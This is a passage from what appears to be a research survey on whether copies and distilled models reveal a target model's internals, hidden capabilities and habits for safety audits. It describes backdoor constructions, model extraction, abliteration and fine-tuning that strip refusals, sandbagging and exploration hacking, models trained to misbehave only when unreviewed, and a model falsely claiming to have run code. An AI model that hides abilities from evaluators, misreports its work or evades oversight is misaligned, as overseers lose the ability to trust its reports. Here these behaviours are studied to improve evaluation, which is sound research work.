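Just before a language model computes probabilities, it has turned the text so far, x, into a list of M numbers called the embedding, f(x). It also has a list of M numbers for each token y, the unembedding g(y). The raw score of y is the dot product f(x) · g(y), which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, the researchers begin from an existing result about models of this form, known as linear identifiability. If two models give exactly the same probabilities to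 every token after every text, and they meet a "diversity" condition, then one invertible matrix A converts the embeddings of one model into those of the other:

f(x) = A f′(x) for every x.

The diversity condition requires the embeddings, and the differences between unembeddings, to span all M dimensions. This is only possible if there are more tokens than dimensions. Language models usually have far more. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

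The proof is short. Equal probabilities imply equal gaps between the scores of any two tokens. For a fixed reference token y₀, this gives

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Under the diversity condition, there are M tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. If L is the matrix with these differences as its columns, and L′ is the corresponding matrix for the other model, the M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Because L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), where the matrix (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ does not depend on x.

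This would be useful to an auditor, because if a weighted sum of the numbers in the surrogate's embedding reveals whether a request is dangerous, a weighted sum of the numbers in the target's embedding would too. But the theorem applies only to the last layer, and it assumes that the models agree exactly on every input, which no test can establish.

#### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have a small KL divergence between their probabilities without having nearly equivalent embeddings. They make a second model by swapping the positions of some of the first model's answers, then make both models more and more confident. This shrinks the divergence, but the embeddings don't become nearly equivalent.

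For example, two image classifiers might each have four labels and two-dimensional embeddings. In model 1, the unembeddings are vectors of length ρ that point north for "cat", east for "dog", south for "car" and west for "ship". Each picture's embedding is a vector of length 1 that points the same way as the unembedding of its correct label. Model 2 is the same, except that the directions for "dog" and "car" are swapped in both the unembeddings and the picture embeddings.

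Given a picture of a cat, both models give "cat" a score of ρ, because the picture's embedding points the same way as the arrow for "cat". In model 1, the arrows for "dog" and "ship" are at right angles to the embedding, so they score 0, while "car" points the opposite way and scores −ρ. In model 2, "car" and "ship" score 0 and "dog" scores −ρ. With ρ = 10, both models give "cat" a probability of about 99.99%. They differ only on unlikely answers, with "dog" about 22,000 times as probable in model 1 as in model 2.

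The KL divergence multiplies each difference by the probability of the answer, so this large difference adds little to it. The divergence is about 0.13 when ρ = 3 and 0.0005 when ρ = 10, and it approaches zero as ρ grows, while the embeddings stay the same.

No matrix can convert model 2's embeddings into model 1's. Cat pictures point north in both models, so the matrix would have to map north to north. It would then also map south to south, because south is north multiplied by −1. But dog pictures point south in model 2 and east in model 1, so the matrix would have to map south to east.

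Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models of this kind. As they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. Their measure of embedding similarity, a correlation that equals 1 when a linear map connects the embeddings, never rose above 0.001.

The hidden difference matters for safety testing if something removes the most likely answer. If "cat" were unavailable, model 1 would output "dog" or "ship", and model 2 would output "car" or "ship". Similarly, two language models that both refuse a request almost every time could respond differently if an attack suppressed the refusal.

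The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The researchers did find something similar when they trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The embeddings of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships in one version, and between those of automobiles and horses in the other. The two versions had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical. The example therefore shows that models with similar test loss can have different internals, but not that models with nearly identical outputs do.

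#### Stricter measures of closeness

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that does limit how different the embeddings can be. It compares the logarithms of probabilities, so a change from one in 10,000 to one in a billion counts heavily. For each token y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x). One of the main terms in the distance is the standard deviation, again across inputs, of

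log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y),

for whichever token makes it largest. Other terms do the same for the reference token and with the roles of inputs and tokens exchanged. In the simulated pair, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence almost vanished.

If the distance is at most ε, and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions, on a scale from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (unrelated). This is demanding for a large model. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.00012. Computing the distance also requires the probabilities of nearly all tokens, including very unlikely ones, which the APIs of closed models don't provide.

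The researchers also trained small networks on an artificial task, with up to 20 seeds for each width (the number of neurons per layer). As the width increased from 16 to 256, the networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar embeddings. Like the work of Fehlauer and colleagues, this suggests that larger models may be more alike, although these networks had only two-dimensional embeddings.

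*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the average squared difference between the two models' logits after shifting each model's logits to average zero. A small logit distance also guarantees similar embeddings. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if every token's probability is always at least some minimum τ, and even then the squared logit distance can be up to 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

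The researchers trained a teacher model to recognize both the species of a bird in a picture and one visible attribute, such as crest color. They then distilled it in two ways.

| Model | Species correct | Attribute recoverable from the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Students trained on logit distance | 92% | 72–75% |

Guessing would identify the attribute about 3% of the time, so the student trained on KL divergence had lost almost all information about it, even though it named species slightly better than its teacher. But the students trained on logit distance ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence too. The student trained on KL divergence could therefore have matched the teacher more closely, and poor optimization, as in the experiments of Stanton and colleagues, may explain some of the lost information. The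 researchers have not yet tried this on language models.

### Exact copies and undetectable differences

An outsider can sometimes copy a network so precisely that the copy agrees with it on every input, but under other conditions two models can differ in ways that no practical test would find.

Exact copying works best on networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network's output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where a neuron switches on or off. An outsider can move along a line of inputs, find where the slope changes, and work out the neuron's weights from the crease. For example, a network that computes 2 · max(0, 3x − 6) has a crease at x = 2 and a slope of 6 beyond it.

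*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used this method on a network with 100,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. With about 3 million queries and in less than an hour, it produced a copy whose output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ (about 0.00000003) on any input. The computation required grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed this exponential growth and demonstrated the improved attack on a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) showed that, in theory, final labels alone can be enough to determine a network's raw output up to a constant factor.

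These results are consistent with the proof by Jagielski and colleagues that some networks take an astronomical number of queries to copy. The proof uses networks designed to differ only in a tiny region of the input space, whereas the creases of these trained networks were easy enough to find.

The assumptions Carlini and colleagues make do not hold for today's language models. They assume that the outsider knows the architecture, can submit any list of real numbers as input and receives outputs at high precision, whereas users of a language model send text and receive sampled text. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the difficulty of extraction depends on the architecture, the type of neuron and the kind of access.

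Even an exact copy of this kind reproduces only the function, so the original and the copy could still respond differently to fine-tuning, as the one-neuron networks A and B did. In an extreme example, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone can convert a network into another of similar size that computes exactly the same function but never changes under gradient descent, the usual training method. An evaluator who tried to fine-tune such a surrogate would conclude that the target was impossible to modify.

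The main result of "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns differences between models that testing can't find. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company adds a backdoor based on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The altered model treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company has chosen. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the clean model.

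Anyone with the key can make any application trigger the backdoor by changing it slightly. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It covers only testers with realistic computing time, since someone with unlimited time could try every input.

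In this construction, triggers are extremely rare unless someone uses the key. Srivastava describes a related construction in which every deployment input is a trigger, but a randomly chosen test input almost never is. It relies on the stronger assumption that some one-way functions can be reversed with a secret "trapdoor". Whoever supplies the deployment inputs must have the trapdoor, and the evaluator must be unable to compute the function, because computing it would make it easy to create a trigger.

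A target with such a backdoor and a surrogate without it could therefore match on every input anyone is able to test and still differ on inputs that trigger the backdoor. A surrogate trained to imitate the target's ordinary answers would almost certainly never encounter the backdoor, but experiments on less carefully hidden triggers are needed to show what copies inherit in practice. The proof assumes that someone builds the backdoor deliberately, and it is not evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar. How much weight an evaluator should give it therefore depends mainly on whether they trust the people who trained the target.

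Access to the weights helps in some cases. With the signature backdoor, someone who inspects the network might notice the part that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce a triggering input. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. They prove this only for networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained features, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding sparse patterns in noisy data are hard. The key to these backdoors is a fixed change that the attacker adds to the input, so anyone who obtains one altered input and its original can recover the key by subtraction. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness.

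## Do models with the same outputs have the same hidden capabilities?

Two models can differ in hidden ways even when nobody has planted a backdoor. One may have a latent capability, an ability that doesn't appear in ordinary use but that prompting or brief further training brings out. Safety training often leaves such abilities in place because it teaches a model not to use certain knowledge without removing that knowledge. In experiments on simple artificial tasks, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning changed a model's existing abilities very little and that further fine-tuning could revive an ability that had seemed lost.

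A latent capability is more worrying than an absent one because people with little data or computing power may be able to bring it out. But the two can look the same when we compare only what models do, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. An evaluator who elicits capabilities from a surrogate therefore needs some reason to think the target has the same ones.

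### Matching a model that never learned Korean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) trained a model to match the outputs of another that had never learned a certain skill, then tested whether the skill was really gone. In the language experiment, a "reference" model with 100 million weights learned from about a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean. An "oracle" model with the same architecture learned from the English text alone. In the arithmetic experiment, the models had 300 million weights. The reference model learned all four operations from equations and word problems, mixed with English text, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

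The researchers then used logit distillation to make the reference model match the oracle. The distillation text included Korean, so the reference model learned to predict Korean as badly as a model that had never seen any. For comparison, they trained a model with random starting weights to match the oracle on the same text. In both versions of the experiment, the KL divergence from the oracle fell toward zero for each student model.

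Finally, they tried to bring the missing skill back by training the oracle and both students for up to 500 steps on Korean (about 8 million tokens) or on multiplication and division mixed with English (about 2 million). They tested each model every five steps and repeated the training at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, so that a badly chosen rate wouldn't make a skill look lost.

The student that had once known Korean relearned it far faster than the oracle learned it. The student with random starting weights was about as slow as the oracle. The same pattern held for multiplication and division, and at every learning rate.

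Since the two students had nearly the same outputs, the difference must have come from their starting weights. Matching the oracle changed how the first student responded to Korean text but seems to have left intact much of what the model had learned about Korean. The one-neuron networks A and B are a small example of the same problem.

More thorough testing would not have solved this problem. The disagreements discussed so far mostly arise on inputs that testers leave out, but here the researchers compared outputs on Korean text itself and found almost no difference. The divergence was not exactly zero, so a trace of Korean may have remained in the first student's outputs, but an evaluator who sees only sampled text from a closed model would be unlikely to notice it.

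### Copies can err in both directions

A copy trained from scratch can make the target look safer than it is. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues took models that had both skills and suppressed one with "unlearning" methods, fine-tuning meant to remove an ability. One method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell only from 88% to 80%. The models quickly relearned the suppressed skill. But when the researchers distilled them into models with random starting weights, these copies learned it much more slowly. Some were nearly as slow as a model that had never been trained on the skill.

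Lee and colleagues recommend this procedure to developers who want to remove a dangerous ability for good. The same result is a warning for evaluators, because a target that has learned to withhold an ability resembles the suppressed model, and an imitation model trained from scratch resembles the distilled copy. An evaluator who fine-tuned the imitation model to see what an attacker could bring out might find very little, even if the target would relearn the ability within a few training steps.

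A copy built on a model with capabilities the target lacks can make the target look more dangerous than it is. The student that had once been able to use Korean was a nearly perfect copy of the oracle, but anyone who fine-tuned it would have wrongly concluded that the oracle had latent Korean ability. Similarly, suppose a developer removed virology papers from a model's training data, and an evaluator then copied the model by fine-tuning an open model trained on those papers. A little extra training could bring out virology knowledge in the copy that the target never had.

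Most imitation models start from an existing open model, so a copy might lack a chemistry skill that the target has but doesn't show, and also have a virology skill that the target lacks. One useful check is to give the copy and its unmodified starting model the same extra training. If both gain the skill equally quickly, the copy's skill probably came from the starting model and is no evidence about the target. The check can't detect skills that the target has and the copy lacks. A copy is unlikely to learn those from the target's ordinary outputs, although some hidden traits can pass to a student model that shares its teacher's starting weights.

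These experiments used very small models and skills that are unusually easy to separate. Half of the reference model's training text was Korean, whereas dangerous knowledge is usually a tiny part of the training data and overlaps with harmless science. A copy that learns ordinary chemistry from its target may come closer to learning dangerous chemistry than an English-only model comes to learning Korean.

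Lee and colleagues also tried intermediate starting points by shrinking a suppressed model's weights, adding random noise, and then training the damaged model to reproduce its earlier outputs. The more they disturbed the weights, the more slowly the model relearned the suppressed skill. Shrinking the weights by 20% noticeably slowed relearning for Korean, while arithmetic required 55% or more. How much hidden ability a copy keeps therefore seems to depend on how far its starting weights are from the original's.

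The largest model they tested was Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. They used WMDP, multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The treatment again slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between slower relearning and general knowledge. The researchers suspect they distilled for too short a time, on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. It is still uncertain how much of a leading model's hidden ability a full-sized copy would lack.

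### Measuring how much training a skill needs

Since outputs don't reveal a latent capability, researchers have looked at how much a model has to learn before the ability appears. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length. For each training example i, let ℓᵢ be the model's loss just before it trains on that example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. Let L be the model's average loss on new examples once training is over. Then

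EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where the sum runs over all the training examples. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 5% to the right answer on the first example and, after training on that example, assigns 90% to the right answer on every later one. The excess loss is log₂(0.9/0.05), or about 4.2 bits, on the first example and zero on the rest. The model presumably had the ability already and only needed to learn that it should use it. If another model improves gradually over 1,000 examples, with an average excess loss of one bit per example, the total is 1,000 bits, and training has probably taught it something new.

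*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level. It often takes only a few bits from a single example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed as much as half of the performance gap between a model without fine-tuning and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it.

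A similar method can distinguish models that look identical to an auditor. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviors that a model can produce but rarely does. The researchers trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a different bad habit, such as failing to warn users of obvious dangers. The habit appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Each version had a control without the habit. Ten kinds of attack brought out the bad behavior equally often in the models and their controls.

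The researchers then trained every model on 450 open examples of the relevant habit, but let the training change only 5% of the weights. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden habit picked it up faster than its control. The difference largely disappeared when training could change too many weights, because the controls then learned the habit as well. An evaluator could therefore miss a real difference between a surrogate and a target by fine-tuning both without limiting how many weights change and comparing only the end results.

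The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had deliberately trained. An earlier search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it hadn't, but no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the adjustable weights could be trained, the model reached 64% of its fully trained level on the false claims and 0% on the other two behaviors. To use the method, however, an evaluator must be able to fine-tune the target and know which behavior to look for. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

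### Removing refusals from the target

Developers, and anyone testing an open-weight model, can avoid the problem of starting weights by altering the target instead of copying it. An altered version starts from the target's own weights, so it normally keeps the target's latent capabilities. Evaluators use such versions to estimate the most an attacker could get from the target after defeating its safeguards.

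Helpful-only versions serve this purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing several helpful-only checkpoints alongside several safety-trained ones and the release candidate. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

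Outsiders can make something similar from open weights by "abliteration". They compare a model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, find a direction that separates the two, and edit the weights to remove that direction. The developers of Apertus 1.5, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights, tested abliterated versions alongside the release candidates. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that the aim was to confirm that the models lacked dangerous capabilities, whether or not they would refuse requests to use them.

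The abliterated versions produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons meant to kill indiscriminately. According to Xu and colleagues, none contained enough information to build the weapon at home or went beyond what is available on the web. They attribute this to "concept collapse". The result is reassuring if the models never had the knowledge. But if abliteration damaged the models and caused the collapse, the originals might know more than the altered versions showed, and an attacker who removed refusals more gently could get at that knowledge. The test also covered only prompting, without further training, and left out making biological and nuclear weapons, which the developers considered impractical for a home attacker.

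Evaluators can look for such damage by testing a model on harmless tasks before and after the change. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) uses MMLU, HellaSwag (everyday understanding), and GSM8K (school mathematics) for this. GSM8K is especially sensitive because a small error in one step can spoil the later ones. For a claim about chemical weapons, a test of ordinary chemistry would be more informative than any of these. A large drop in the score would mean the altered version can't serve as an upper estimate.

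Testing an altered version can also underestimate the target's capabilities because the altered version still refuses. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared newer open models with their predecessors after applying the usual method for removing refusals to both. In four of five pairs, the newer model refused more often than the older one, by between 4.7 and 36.9 percentage points. The margin of error was about 15 points for most pairs, so only the largest difference, between two OLMo models, is well beyond chance.

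Even so, remaining refusals can distort a capability score. If a model refuses 37% of the questions and answers 60% of the others correctly, an evaluator who counts refusals as failures would score it at 38% and greatly underestimate its ability. Reporting refusals separately helps, but the refused questions may include the most dangerous ones.

### Training the target to be as dangerous as possible

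An attacker who has a model's weights can also train it further. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who has technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

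They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero, and with some tuning it scored about as well as before on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a difficult science test. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. They also had another model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

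In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On a test of long answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version did better than human experts. In cybersecurity, the gains were within the margin of error. The released model had never refused these tasks, and browsing rarely helped. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

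The researchers compared these results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

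This is better evidence about the worst case than a test of the released model, whose refusals would have hidden much of its biological knowledge. Wallace and colleagues also tried several other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, and none added more than four percentage points. But they acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown software flaws, and the tools they gave the model were simple. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the missing documents. That would teach the model a new capability instead of eliciting a latent one, but the distinction matters little when assessing the risk of an open-weight release.

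If outsiders can't fine-tune a closed model, a version with added specialist knowledge overstates what they could get from it. A helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse requests, is a closer match. Wallace and colleagues used such a version of o3 to estimate what an attacker could achieve by getting around the model's refusals.

### Upper estimates and lower bounds

Researchers describe the results of such tests as either a lower or an upper bound on a model's capabilities. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's capability evaluation is a lower bound, because others may elicit more from the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, but adds that evaluators can stand in for attackers only if they are at least as capable as the attackers.

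These positions are compatible. A score shows that the model can do at least that well. It is an upper bound on what attackers can achieve only if they have no better methods, data or tools than the testers. OpenAI's result is therefore an estimate for attackers with the resources its researchers assumed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that a capability claim is about only one test configuration if it doesn't state how the testers elicited the capability.

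The estimate can also go out of date. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) notes that people have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release. The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests as methods improve and add safeguards if the results get worse. Once the weights are public, the developer can still repeat the tests but can't withdraw the model.

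The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research argues that helpful-only training is likely to remove a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance would also show up during the training. But the training might not change a model that sandbags only on a few strategically important tests. To rule this out, an evaluator needs either evidence that the model can't carry out such a strategy or further training on the dangerous task itself.

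Further training can usually recover abilities that have been artificially hidden in a model. Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to reveal an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit it without the password. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective method. But *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that the kind of fine-tuning matters. It trained models to underperform on particular tasks and then applied reinforcement learning, in one case in a simulation of OpenAI's biology set-up. Some of the models kept underperforming because reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that a model produces, and these models avoided producing them.

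Fine-tuning on examples of correct work quickly restored the hidden abilities, so a flat score under reinforcement learning alone is weak evidence that an ability is absent. Jang and colleagues built in the resistance deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show that released models resist in this way. Evaluators can add training on correct examples when they have them, but good examples may be scarce for the most dangerous tasks. Redwood Research also warns that a model may do worse by imitating human demonstrations than by using its own strategies. If so, this kind of training would also underestimate the model's ability.

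## Which dispositions does a copy inherit from a model's outputs?

A copy trained on a model's ordinary outputs can miss the model's hidden abilities but still pick up some of its habits and preferences, even from text that seems unrelated to them. Whether the copy inherits a disposition depends largely on how often that disposition affects what the model writes. A broad trait, such as a fondness for cats or a willingness to risk harming people, slightly changes many outputs. Trigger-conditioned behavior appears only when the input contains a particular cue and leaves other outputs almost unchanged, so a copy can learn little about it from ordinary text.

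### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model gets a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) telling it that it loves cats, and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on them without the cat prompt. When asked for its favorite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

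Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same trained weights.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues suggests why the starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student start from identical weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs on an input x then change by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) records how strongly each weight affects each output. The student now takes one gradient step toward the teacher's outputs, with half the squared difference as the loss and a learning rate η. Its weights move by

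δ = η · E[ J(x)ᵀJ(x) ] Δ,

where E is the average over the training inputs. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ · δ = η · E[ |J(x)Δ|² ].

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, and it moves toward the teacher whenever the teacher's outputs have changed on any of the training inputs. If the teacher took a gradient step to get better at a task, the student's small step also makes the student better at that task, or at least no worse, whatever the training inputs are about.

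Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, and its answer to a question about animals is a. Training the teacher on the animal question raises its a to 0.1, so its number answer also rises to 0.1. The student starts with the same weights and is trained only on the teacher's number answer. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises both of its weights to 0.05. Its number answer now matches the teacher's, and its animal answer has risen half as much as the teacher's, without any training on the animal question. A different model might compute its number answer from weights that don't affect its animal answer, in which case copying the number answer would leave the animal answer unchanged.

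The theorem covers a single small step, but real distillation takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may no longer move the student toward the teacher, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. The theorem also doesn't quantify the strength of the effect or cover cases where the starting weights differ.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over many training steps. They used small networks with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher to recognize digits using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student, which had the same starting weights as the teacher, to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw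 a digit in training, but it recognized 55% of test digits on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

About 78% of the student's training steps pointed very slightly toward better digit recognition. Removing that part of each step reduced accuracy to 10%, but the student still matched the three extra outputs just as well. Both kinds of student therefore copied everything the teacher had shown them equally well, but only those trained with the full steps learned to read digits.

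### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile product of one fine-tuning method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix W₀ the new weights are

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the change. The number r is the rank. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8 the addition has only 65,536.

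In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

How strongly the trait showed also depended on the system prompt. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the student mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, which introduced the model as Qwen, and in 12.9% under an empty prompt. For cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect. An evaluator who tests a copy under a different system prompt from the one used to train it could therefore miss a trait that the copy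 has inherited.

The dependence on LoRA is more doubtful. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also reports no effect from training all the weights, in three models. But *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) reports the effect at every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports it after training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The failures with full fine-tuning may therefore be due to poorly chosen settings.

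Tang and colleagues also found that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. They compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers, and counted the runs in which the student favored the teacher's animal more than any control did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
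| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect between different models is real but small. In the strongest cases with Pythia, the student often had to train for so long that it became worse at ordinary text. An outsider copying a closed model has to start from different weights, so lists of numbers would probably transfer very little. More would probably transfer when developers copy their own models or start from an earlier checkpoint.

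Preferences passed between models more easily when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. In another experiment, students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In one set of tests on small Pythia models, pairs that shared a base model had no consistent advantage.

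A copy can also inherit a trait similar to the model's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colors, animals and cities, then measured how much more likely each student became to give each possible answer. A teacher that preferred emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer's probability rose more than that of the teacher's preferred answer. An evaluator who checks a copy for one suspected trait should therefore check for similar traits too.

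These experiments used harmless preferences because they are easy to measure. Researchers can apply the same procedure to safety by giving the teacher an unsafe habit.

### How much unsafe behavior passes to a copy?

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals by different amounts and measured how much of the weakening passed to its students. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove a direction. They instead subtracted the same kind of direction from the teacher's activations while it answered harmless prompts. The students were fresh copies of the original model, trained on those answers. A control student was trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered unsafely, according to GPT-4.1.

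| Strength of the change | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues divide the rise in the student's unsafe answers by the rise in the teacher's. For Qwen2.5 at the strongest setting, this gives (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 61%. For Llama-2, it gives 25% and 32% at the two strongest settings and close to zero at weaker settings.

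An evaluator who tested these students in place of their teachers would have greatly underestimated the danger. The Llama-2 teacher that answered 45 harmful requests produced a student that answered only 5, hardly more than the control. These students started from models that already refused harmful requests, and training on harmless answers only partly undid this. Jahan and Sun's medical copy, which started from a model that rarely refused, was less safe than its target.

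The experiment doesn't show that the student learned a weakness specific to refusals, because König and colleagues did not test a teacher altered in a random direction. Such a teacher might also produce odd text that weakens a student's safety training. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs were garbled.

### Distilled agents that delete too readily

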